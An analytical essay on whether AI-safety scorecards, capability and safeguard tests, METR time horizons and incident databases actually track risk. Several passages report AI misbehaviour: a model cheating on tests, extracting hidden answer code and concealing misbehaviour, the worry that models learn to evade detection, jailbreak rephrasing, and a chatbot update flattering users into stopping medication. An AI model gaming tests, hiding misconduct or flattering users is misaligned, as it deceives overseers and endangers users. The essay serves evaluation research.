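A higher score means that a company has made more of the promises on the list, in firmer language, but not that it keeps them. Some companies may add promises mainly to improve their reputation. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The researchers also did not judge whether a promised safeguard would work. As with the Illinois audits, a company can do well with thresholds too lax to catch anything before release. Conversely, a careful company that publishes little will score worse than it deserves.

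The researchers suggest that moving from the median to the 54% in the bottom row could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks correlate with lower risk. They did not test that assumption. They also disclose that their organisation helped G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, write its framework.

### When a score changes

Scores like these go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is more recent and broader. It covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six domains, including results on safety benchmarks and records of serious incidents. To score safety frameworks, the institute uses criteria from SaferAI, a non-profit that updated its own company ratings in July 2026.

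Seven experts each graded the domains that matched their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

Anthropic scored 2.67 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Its overall score barely changed, but its grade changed in all six domains. For instance, its risk assessment grade fell from B to C+, while its governance and accountability grade rose from B− to B. OpenAI's overall score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, but that was enough to lower its grade from C+ to C.

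Even large changes can be hard to interpret. xAI's score fell from 1.17 to 0.65, but this was also the first time it had not answered the institute's survey. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company answered, so not answering can directly lower its grade. The institute had also added two indicators and a new expert since the last edition. It acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

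Even if a measure of safety practice is accurate, readers need to compare it with what the models can do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute. If safeguards stopped 90% of misuse attempts in two successive years, but more capable models attracted three times as many attempts in the second year, three times as many would succeed even though the safeguards' score stayed the same.

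Different scorecards can also disagree about the same company. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C+ for its safety framework and Meta a D+, but the 65-criterion assessment put Meta slightly ahead that same month. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%. According to the 65-criterion assessment, Google DeepMind lost points there because its framework used more discretionary language, and other assessments give credit for things like safety research. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that scorecards define good practice differently, and a policymaker who picks one also adopts its definition.

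### Scores for countries

Governments are also hard to score because their rules differ in legal force. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (August 2026), Prabhakar, R S and colleagues point out that a binding law and detailed voluntary guidance can address the same conduct but create different duties. Their framework scores a country's whole portfolio of laws, institutions, funding programmes and guidance instead of its best-known law. Assessors tie each score to the provision that supports it. Prabhakar and colleagues say the result describes what a policy provides on paper and "does not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes."

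The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, covers slightly more than written rules. Researchers for the conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, checked 130 yes-or-no facts about each of 24 countries, such as whether a regulator had penalised a specific AI product. For facts about implementation, they required a record of action, such as enforcement or an emergency exercise. They then used fixed rules to place each country in one of five tiers, from S at the top to D, on each of 22 indicators. They did not combine the tiers into a national score or ranking.

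Sixteen of the 24 countries reached one of the top two tiers for setting and updating standards. Only six did so for reporting incidents and near misses (events that could have led to serious harm but did not), and five for controls on how AI is deployed.

The tiers are still only distant evidence about risk. On laws and policies, a country reaches the second tier if it has at least one legal measure from a list and has taken at least one regulatory action. A bill still before parliament counts as a legal measure, and a regulator's meeting about a particular product counts as an action. The top tier requires a penalty, ban or other decision concerning a product, so a country could not reach it if its companies had never given regulators a reason to make such a decision. A country could therefore move up because its regulator became more active or because its companies behaved worse.

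High-income countries scored higher overall. Part of their lead may come from having better official websites, since a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched.

### From good governance to lower risk

National scores do not measure how organisations apply the rules. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, the stress test of the American risk management framework, examined this in a simulated organisation. The study had the language model GPT-5.5 play one of four people at a consumer lender, ranging from a senior executive to the owner of the AI system, and use the framework to handle a problem. The system was either a conventional model that scores loan risk or an AI "copilot" that helps staff assess applications. The problem was a poorly justified refusal, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, or staff coming to rely too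 heavily on the system. Five responses to each of the 24 combinations gave 120 in total.

A language model then graded each response against a fixed rubric. One grade, for "governance translatability", measured whether work under the framework could move through the organisation and lead to action. It had four components, each graded 0, 1 or 2, including whether the problem reached someone with the authority to change something. The researchers took the lowest of the four grades instead of the average, so grades of 2, 2, 2 and 0 would score 0 instead of a respectable 1.5. The lowest grade is the better summary if a warning never reaches anyone who can act on it.

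By this standard 57 responses were strong, including all 30 from the senior executive but only 3 of the 30 from the system owner. Only 22 of these strong responses got full credit for risk reduction. The rest fell short mainly on "structural fit", meaning whether the framework addressed the system as people actually used it. The loan-scoring model always had full fit, because its scores and thresholds give managers something definite to correct. The copilot often did not, because much of its risk came from how staff read its text and relied on it.

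Of the 57 strong responses, 19 concerned the copilot and lacked full fit, so none of them got full credit. The other 38 had full fit, but 16 of them did not get full credit because they lacked a concrete mechanism for reducing harm, which was also required.

These proportions are weak evidence about real lenders. A language model graded the work of a language model, and the researchers describe the scoring as an unvalidated diagnostic tool. Some of the result also follows from the rubric, which defined risk reduction as coming after valuable governance, so a response with weak governance could hardly have earned full credit. The study is more useful for identifying what scorecards leave out. Few of them cover which decision a safeguard is supposed to change, or how that change would prevent harm.

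### A preparedness score meets a pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic tested a score of this kind in public health. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which rated 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. COVID-19 began to spread within months, and both countries had higher death rates than most other rich countries.

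Early in the pandemic, countries with higher index scores tended to have higher recorded death rates, the opposite of what one would expect if preparedness saved lives. Some later analyses linked higher scores with lower mortality, so an analyst's conclusion about the index could have depended on when she compared scores with deaths.

Critics concluded that the index lacked predictive validity because it measured countries' capabilities without accounting for how they would use them. Laboratories and emergency plans earn points, but they help only if leaders use them promptly and the public cooperates.

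Defenders replied that crude mortality, or recorded deaths divided by population, was a poor test. The virus reached some well-connected countries early, before doctors knew how to treat it. Highly rated countries also tend to have older populations and to record deaths more completely.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in every country the disease kills 0.1% of infected people under 65 and 5% of those over 65, and that infection is equally common at all ages. Then 1.08% of infected people die in a country where 20% of the population is over 65, and about 0.35% die in a country where 5% is. If the younger country also records only half its deaths, its recorded death rate is less than a sixth of the older country's, although both have protected people equally well.

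The defenders are right about crude mortality, but results that favour the index need as much scrutiny as those that count against it. Richer countries tend to have higher scores and more money for hospitals and vaccines, so wealth may explain part of any link between high scores and low mortality. Even a fairly strong hypothetical correlation of −0.55 would account for only about 30% of the variation in death rates (0.55² ≈ 0.30). A fairer test would use age-adjusted excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) over a period chosen in advance.

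AI scorecards would be harder to test, even against frequent harms such as fraud, because there are few developers to compare. With 12 companies, a correlation of −0.55 would fail the usual two-sided 5% significance test, which requires a correlation of at least 0.58 in either direction.

### Finding gaps and checking promises

Practice scores are more useful for finding missing safeguards. In the December 2025 assessment, all 12 developers scored 10% or less for having a process to discover new kinds of risk, and none published estimates of how probable or severe its modelled risks were. A regulator can ask why without first showing that the scores correlate with harm. A company may do these things without disclosing them, but it can easily correct the record. Similarly, the World Internet Conference gives officials in 18 countries a specific reason to examine how they collect reports of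 AI incidents.

Scorecards also help outsiders check companies' promises if assessors keep their criteria stable and publish the evidence for each one. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous limits. It calls companies' stated commitments an "unreliable proxy" for what they do.

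xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version, published in August 2025, left them out. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capabilities. A reader who saw only xAI's total score would have missed this.

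## Do tests of AI models track risk?

Tests of AI models come closer to measuring harm than scorecards, which mostly describe what developers promise. The tests measure the systems themselves, the third link in the chain from an audit law to less harm. Developers can also run these tests before release, without waiting for incidents. But different tests measure different things, and a successful policy would not move all the results in the same direction.

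### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A *capability* test measures what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, when testers try to get its best performance. A *propensity* test measures what it tends to do by default, such as flattering users or cheating on a task. A *safeguard* test measures how hard it is to misuse the model, for example how often testers get help that the developer meant to block, or how long it takes them.

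*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why capability alone is weak evidence of risk. Showing that a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether the way it is deployed allows serious consequences. For example, a model that can write malicious code is more dangerous in a product that also lets it run the code.

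| Test | Policy that could move it | Change if the policy works | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Limits on training, or on dangerous material in the training data | Lower dangerous capability | Whether anyone tries to cause harm |
| Propensity | Duties to find and correct bad behaviour | Less bad behaviour | Deliberate misuse by people |
| Safeguards | Duties to protect models against misuse | Fewer successful attempts, or more work for each | Misuse of other, less protected models |

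Most AI laws, including the Illinois Act, are not meant to make models less capable. Capability scores will probably keep rising under them, even if the laws work. The scores are more useful as key risk indicators, which a regulator can use to judge how strong the safeguards need to be. A rule about training data is an exception, because it could make models less capable in dangerous areas. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the data prevented models from acquiring dangerous capabilities, including knowledge about biological threats.

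Propensity scores are harder to interpret, because a lower score does not always mean lower risk. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and noted that it cheated and concealed misbehaviour. But METR (2026) found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse ones. METR could become more concerned if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because the models might have learned to evade detection. A regulator would therefore need evidence about how well a developer monitors its models before treating a falling rate of misbehaviour as progress.

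### Safety scores that rise with capability

Some benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) that developers report as measures of safety largely measure capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safetywashing* for the language models of the time.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1.
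2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these benchmarks on which the models differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score meant a safer model. A correlation of 100% means that both put the models in the same order, and −100% means the reverse order.

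| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9 |
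| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the benchmarks in the first three rows look like more capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A company could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, a practice Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

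Suppose average TruthfulQA scores rose by ten points in the two years after a safety law. Developers would probably have achieved much of that anyway by making their models more capable, so the rise would be poor evidence that the law worked. Users might still benefit from fewer false answers. On benchmarks where scores tend to worsen as capability rises, a policy might achieve a lot by keeping them constant, for example by preventing an increase in sycophancy.

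The choice of formula can determine whether a benchmark tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration on the same questions. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, but root mean squared calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. The correlations differ because the Brier score is the squared calibration error plus the average of *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability that an answer given at a particular level of confidence is correct.

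A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of zero. So is a model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the Brier score's extra term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second. Lower is better, so the Brier score favours the second model even though the two are equally well calibrated.

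The study covered only 26 models, so a correlation of −31.4% has a rough 95% confidence interval from −63% to +8%, and resistance to these prompts may have been unrelated to capability. The correlations also cannot separate the effect of capability from that of anything else the strongest developers did differently, such as more safety training. And as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, a benchmark with a low correlation is not necessarily a good one.

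The figures are also dated, since they describe models from 2024 or earlier. Ren and colleagues thought that some benchmarks had measured something distinct from capability in older models but later came to track it. Later evidence does support their more general point that more capable models do not necessarily behave better. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up, although it believes the wording of the instructions can affect this rate.

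An analyst can avoid much of the problem by testing the same model with and without a safeguard, which keeps capability nearly constant. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have often ignored such norms, and they prefer benchmarks whose design already controls for capability.

### The evaluation gap

Even a benchmark that isolates safety may not predict behaviour in use. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between performance in pre-release tests and in the real world an "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, training language models to sound warm or empathetic raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The errors included promoting conspiracy theories and giving unsafe medical advice. These models still had similar benchmark scores to the more reliable ones, so a regulator comparing only those scores would have missed the increase in dangerous answers.

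*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) breaks the gap for a model *f* into parts:

R_D(*f*) − R_B(*f*) ≈ Σₐ Γₐ

Here R_D is performance in deployment, R_B is performance on the benchmark, and each Γₐ is the contribution of one assumption *a* that the benchmark relies on. For example, a benchmark might assume that patients describe their symptoms as clearly as an exam question does. The size of each Γₐ depends on the order in which the analyst drops the assumptions, so the formula gives only a rough ranking of which ones to test first.

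The gap between test scores and real performance can be very small or very large, depending on how closely the test resembles the real task. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering projects, scores AI agents' work on examples they could see and on hidden ones. On five tasks where the hidden cases resembled the visible ones, the visible scores were at most 3.1 points higher. On two tasks where the work had to transfer to new machines or new regions, the visible scores were 67 to 70 points higher. Grading on visible cases would have given the three strongest models scored this way 64 points instead of 48.

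Those tests measure engineering skill, but the same problem is likely to be worse for tests of safeguards, because attackers look for the cases that testers missed. Bengio and colleagues note that rephrasing a harmful request can sometimes get past a model's safety training.

It is less clear how common large gaps are. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark results were often not reliably useful. A collection of documented cases can't establish what share of all deployments have this problem.

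### How many clean trials are enough?

A test can also be too small to find rare failures, however realistic it is. Suppose a model fails each independent trial with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model has no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, while a claim of less than one in a million needs about 3 million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high. If people made 10 million dangerous requests a year, the model would give about ten dangerous answers.

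Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The preprint reviews eight widely used test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. The suites are large enough to give useful evidence about common failures. Suppose an analyst thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If the model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, one of the suites, the probability that the higher rate is correct falls from 50% to about 7%. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%.

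Measuring a reduction takes many more trials than setting an upper bound. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,680 prompts for each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. By the same arithmetic, detecting a halving of catastrophes would take about 3,700 years of data before a law and another 3,700 after it. None of the eight suites is large enough, and testers using AdvBench would detect the improvement only 23% of the time.

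These numbers hold only if the trials are independent, but many test prompts are variations on a few templates. If *m* prompts share each template and their results have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is roughly *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. With 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. If none of the 300 produced a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be roughly 3.4% instead of 1%.

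Developers also need to state what they are counting. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, in which Anthropic flagged 4 of 328 prompts for harmful responses. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Outsiders can therefore estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one.

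Test prompts must also resemble those the model will receive in use. Kaur compared the prompts in two test suites with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But most of the real queries were ordinary, and a test of misuse should resemble attacks, so this is only limited evidence against the suites. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to use for comparison. Results must also hold for new phrasings and new kinds of attack. Otherwise, the developer may have fixed only the model's responses to the wording used in the test.

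Better testing can compensate for a small sample. Suppose that an expert red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then divide the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to do the same if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. But if the campaign succeeded equally often against unsafe and acceptable models, its failure would provide no evidence. Kaur therefore recommends trying the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability and estimating how often it succeeds against acceptable models. These percentages are illustrative, and the success rate against acceptable models is particularly hard to obtain.

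### One model, three time horizons

METR's *time horizon* is among the best-known indicators of AI capability. It expresses the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times experts on most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has each AI agent attempt every task six times. It then fits a curve for the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a human time *t*. The curve has the form

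P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β],

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h* the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the agent works for two hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on a scoring decision. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

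| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons in METR's original series double every four months. At that pace, the choice of rule for scoring cheating changes the result as much as 18 months of progress would. It is not obvious which rule suits a measure of risk. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants the work done properly, but a model's ability to get around the rules of a test may itself be dangerous.

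METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

Time horizons had become imprecise even without cheating. METR needs some tasks that a model can't do to locate the point where it starts to fail, and few such tasks remain for strong models. The newsletter Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of the hardest tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

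Equal multiples of the time horizon may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

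In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin makes the more fundamental objection that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed on them were a small, biased sample. METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work and has found that agents do worse on messier ones. This makes the horizon a poor guide to which jobs AI can do. It matters less for tracking whether models are improving at the same kinds of task, as long as those tasks remain hard enough.

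On November 20, 2026, METR published a later measurement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The rest of the title describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

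Adding harder tasks extends the range of the measure but can make new results hard to compare with old ones, because a change in the horizon may come from the new tasks rather than from the models. METR can check for this by retesting older models. METR (2026) did so when it introduced its previous set of tasks in January, but it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, which were wide.

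### Does more work for attackers mean less harm?

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. This measure is harder to inflate than the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses. A developer can raise a refusal rate by blocking the easy prompts in a public test, but an expert can keep changing her approach. Policy can also move the measure in a predictable direction, since a law requiring stronger safeguards should increase the time. A required minimum number of hours could serve as a key control indicator.

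But the time varies with the tester's skill, tools and luck, so a single result is very uncertain. Suppose, as a simplification, that an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of work. If two models are equally hard to defeat and one expert attempts each, the chance that the second takes at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*). An increase from 1 hour to 10 or more would happen by luck about 9% of the time, and the increase would have to be at least 19-fold to pass a one-sided 5% test. A reliable comparison would require several experts to repeat the test independently because, as Kaur points out, a hundred attempts by one expert who learns from each still count as a single trial.

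Even an accurately measured increase in the hours needed to misuse a model may have little effect on harm. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and that each would succeed after the same amount of work as the institute's experts. 900 would give up within an hour, 90 would persist for between 1 and 10 hours, and 10 would continue for hundreds of hours. Raising the required time from a few minutes to 1 hour would stop most of them, and raising it to 10 hours would leave only the last 10. Raising it to 100 hours would stop nobody else. If those 10 are also the people most able to carry out a serious attack, most of the catastrophic risk would remain even though successful attempts had fallen by 99%.

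Attackers can also share what they find. If one person spends 100 hours defeating a safeguard and publishes the method, the next person may need only minutes. The harm then depends more on how quickly the developer notices and repairs the weakness than on how long the first attack took. A regulator could separately measure the time from the first successful misuse to an effective repair.

Finally, people who want dangerous help can choose among models. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run outside the developer's control. If such a model can give the same help, making safeguards ten times stronger at every other company may only change which model attackers use. For each kind of misuse, a regulator should therefore look at the shortest time needed to get past the safeguards of any model that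 could help, because the average could rise for years while the easiest model to misuse stays just as easy.

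## Do incidents and near misses track risk?

Incident reports describe what people did with a model, whereas testers have to guess how people will use or attack it. Incident data therefore measure a later step between passing a law and reducing harm than test results do. But analysts see only the incidents that someone noticed, traced to AI and made public, and that share of incidents can change even if the AI systems do not.

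### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection built from news reports and volunteers' submissions. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The other main source is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which the OECD compiles by grouping news stories about the same event.

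The OECD defines an *incident* as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It defines a *hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident (both definitions are quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The monitor includes both, so its total mixes actual and potential harm.

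*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines these databases with a third. Removing hazards and duplicates left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone. An analyst who used only one database would have missed many of them.

The incidents also vary widely in scale. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. That month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Each counts as one incident, so a yearly total is a poor measure of how many people AI harmed or how badly.

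### Six filters between a harm and a database entry

A harm must pass through six filters before it appears in a database, and each filter can become stricter or looser even if the AI systems don't change.

| Filter | What has to happen | What could change the share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | A company hires more moderators |
| Attribution | Somebody connects it to AI | Fraud victims learn that criminals can clone voices |
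| Recording | Somebody writes down what happened | Hospitals add a question about AI to their accident forms |
| Disclosure | Somebody makes the record public | Lawsuits make companies more secretive |
| Capture | The database's editors or software find it | Newspapers lose interest in routine AI failures |
| Scope | The event fits the database's rules | Editors broaden their definition |

If each of the six filters let through 60% of harms, fewer than 5% would reach the database (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). Raising the share at one filter to 90% would increase the number of entries by half.

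AI problems are easiest to detect when they are widespread and easy to mock. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter users and encourage some to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that many serious flaws affect only a few users and would never go viral. They propose that people report bad experiences with a particular system to an organisation that looks for patterns, much as American health agencies collect reports of vaccine side effects.

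Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the financial filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. The filings at least mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information that people rely on. Investors care more about system failures because these cost the company money.

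Incident databases that rely on news tend to contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). A law against discrimination could therefore prevent a great deal of harm without visibly changing the number of entries.

### When safer systems produce more reports

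Suppose a policy halves the harm per use of a chatbot while use triples. The policy also makes people more willing to report harm, so the share of cases that reach a database doubles.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million | 3 times |
| Harms per million uses | 200 | 100 | Half |
| True harms | 200 | 300 | 1.5 times |
| Share reported | 10% | 20% | Double |
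| Reported harms | 20 | 60 | 3 times |
| Reported harms per million uses | 20 | 20 | None |

Each use is half as dangerous, yet actual incidents rise by 50% and reported incidents triple. A newspaper could accurately report that AI incidents had tripled since the policy took effect, and most readers would conclude that the policy had failed.

Dividing by exposure does not reveal the improvement either. The reported rate is 20 per million uses in both years, because the increase in reporting exactly hides the fall in harm. The arithmetic behind this is

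reported incidents = uses × harm per use × share reported.

Even if an analyst knows how much the number of reported incidents and the use of AI have changed, she can't work out the change in harm per use without some evidence about how the share of incidents that get reported has changed.

### Correcting for use, delay and attention

Abraham and colleagues borrow their corrections from public health, where officials also work with late and incomplete reports of disease. Their model adjusts the incident count for reporting delays, exposure and media attention. It then assigns each month to a phase, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated".

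The correction for reporting delays matters most for recent months. If only 40% of past incidents reached the database within three months, an analyst who has found 8 incidents from the latest quarter would estimate a final count of 20. Without this correction, the latest quarter would nearly always look like an improvement. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days. The correction fails if reporting speeds up or slows down. It also requires the date each harm began, which Allmendinger and colleagues could find for only 1,036 of their 1,901 incidents.

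Exposure is easy to measure for autonomous vehicles being tested in California, because the state requires the companies testing them to report the miles they drive. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of "stars" that users had given eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. A star shows that somebody liked a tool, but it doesn't measure how often people use it.

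They corrected the deepfake data for attention with Google Trends, which measures how often people search for a term. The model has the form

expected incidents = exposure × exp(*a* + *b* × attention),

where *a* and *b* are numbers estimated from the data. If actual incidents exceed what exposure and attention predict, the model treats the excess as a sign of higher risk. But serious incidents also cause people to search for deepfakes. If a wave of real frauds raises both searches and reports, the correction will remove some of the increase that it is supposed to detect.

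With these adjustments, the deepfake signal rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The result held after changes to several of the model's settings, but classifying the later period required judgement. Under the full classification rules, it was "endemic and mitigated", meaning that controls were containing the harm. Abraham and colleagues called it "unmitigated" instead, because nobody had shown that any intervention had lastingly reduced the risk. Their caution is reasonable, but it means the model could not determine whether safeguards were working, which a policymaker would want to know.

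### Checking a database against official records

California also requires companies to report each collision of an autonomous test vehicle within ten days, so Abraham and colleagues could compare the AI Incident Database with a fairly complete official record.

The two monthly series were barely correlated, at 0.123, so one accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Allowing for media delays of up to six months did not produce a statistically significant correlation. When Abraham and colleagues assigned a phase to each month, the two sources agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

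The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database. California's records are meant to include minor scrapes, which rarely make the news. The database series also appears to include Teslas driven under human supervision and a few incidents in other states, which California's records would not cover. The paper counts 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, but there are only 74, so the exact figures may be slightly off. Still, an official could have learned almost nothing from the database about the monthly trend in California's crashes.

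The number of incidents in the database stayed flat, while the rate per mile driven fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing use, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. This is plausible, but chance could easily produce a fall of that size (*p* = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no improvement in safety per mile.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that no model of this kind is adequate alone and that experts should interpret its results. To demonstrate this, they read the database entries and identified when Waymo and Cruise, two self-driving car companies, expanded or left California. These dates matched important changes in the risk. But they already knew the industry's history and had seen the official records, so a fair test would require experts without that knowledge.

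### How many cases go unreported?

Mengesha and colleagues use database counts as a lower bound on true harm. They then use other available sources, such as surveys, to estimate harm and exposure separately. They decline to classify the trend if experts' plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

Even a lower bound can jump for reasons unrelated to safety. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 figure came from only 12 entries. Nine described individual people or safety tests, so nearly all the cases must have come from the other three, which summarised many conversations. One of these was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company that publishes an honest estimate of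 harm can therefore appear to have increased it several-thousandfold.

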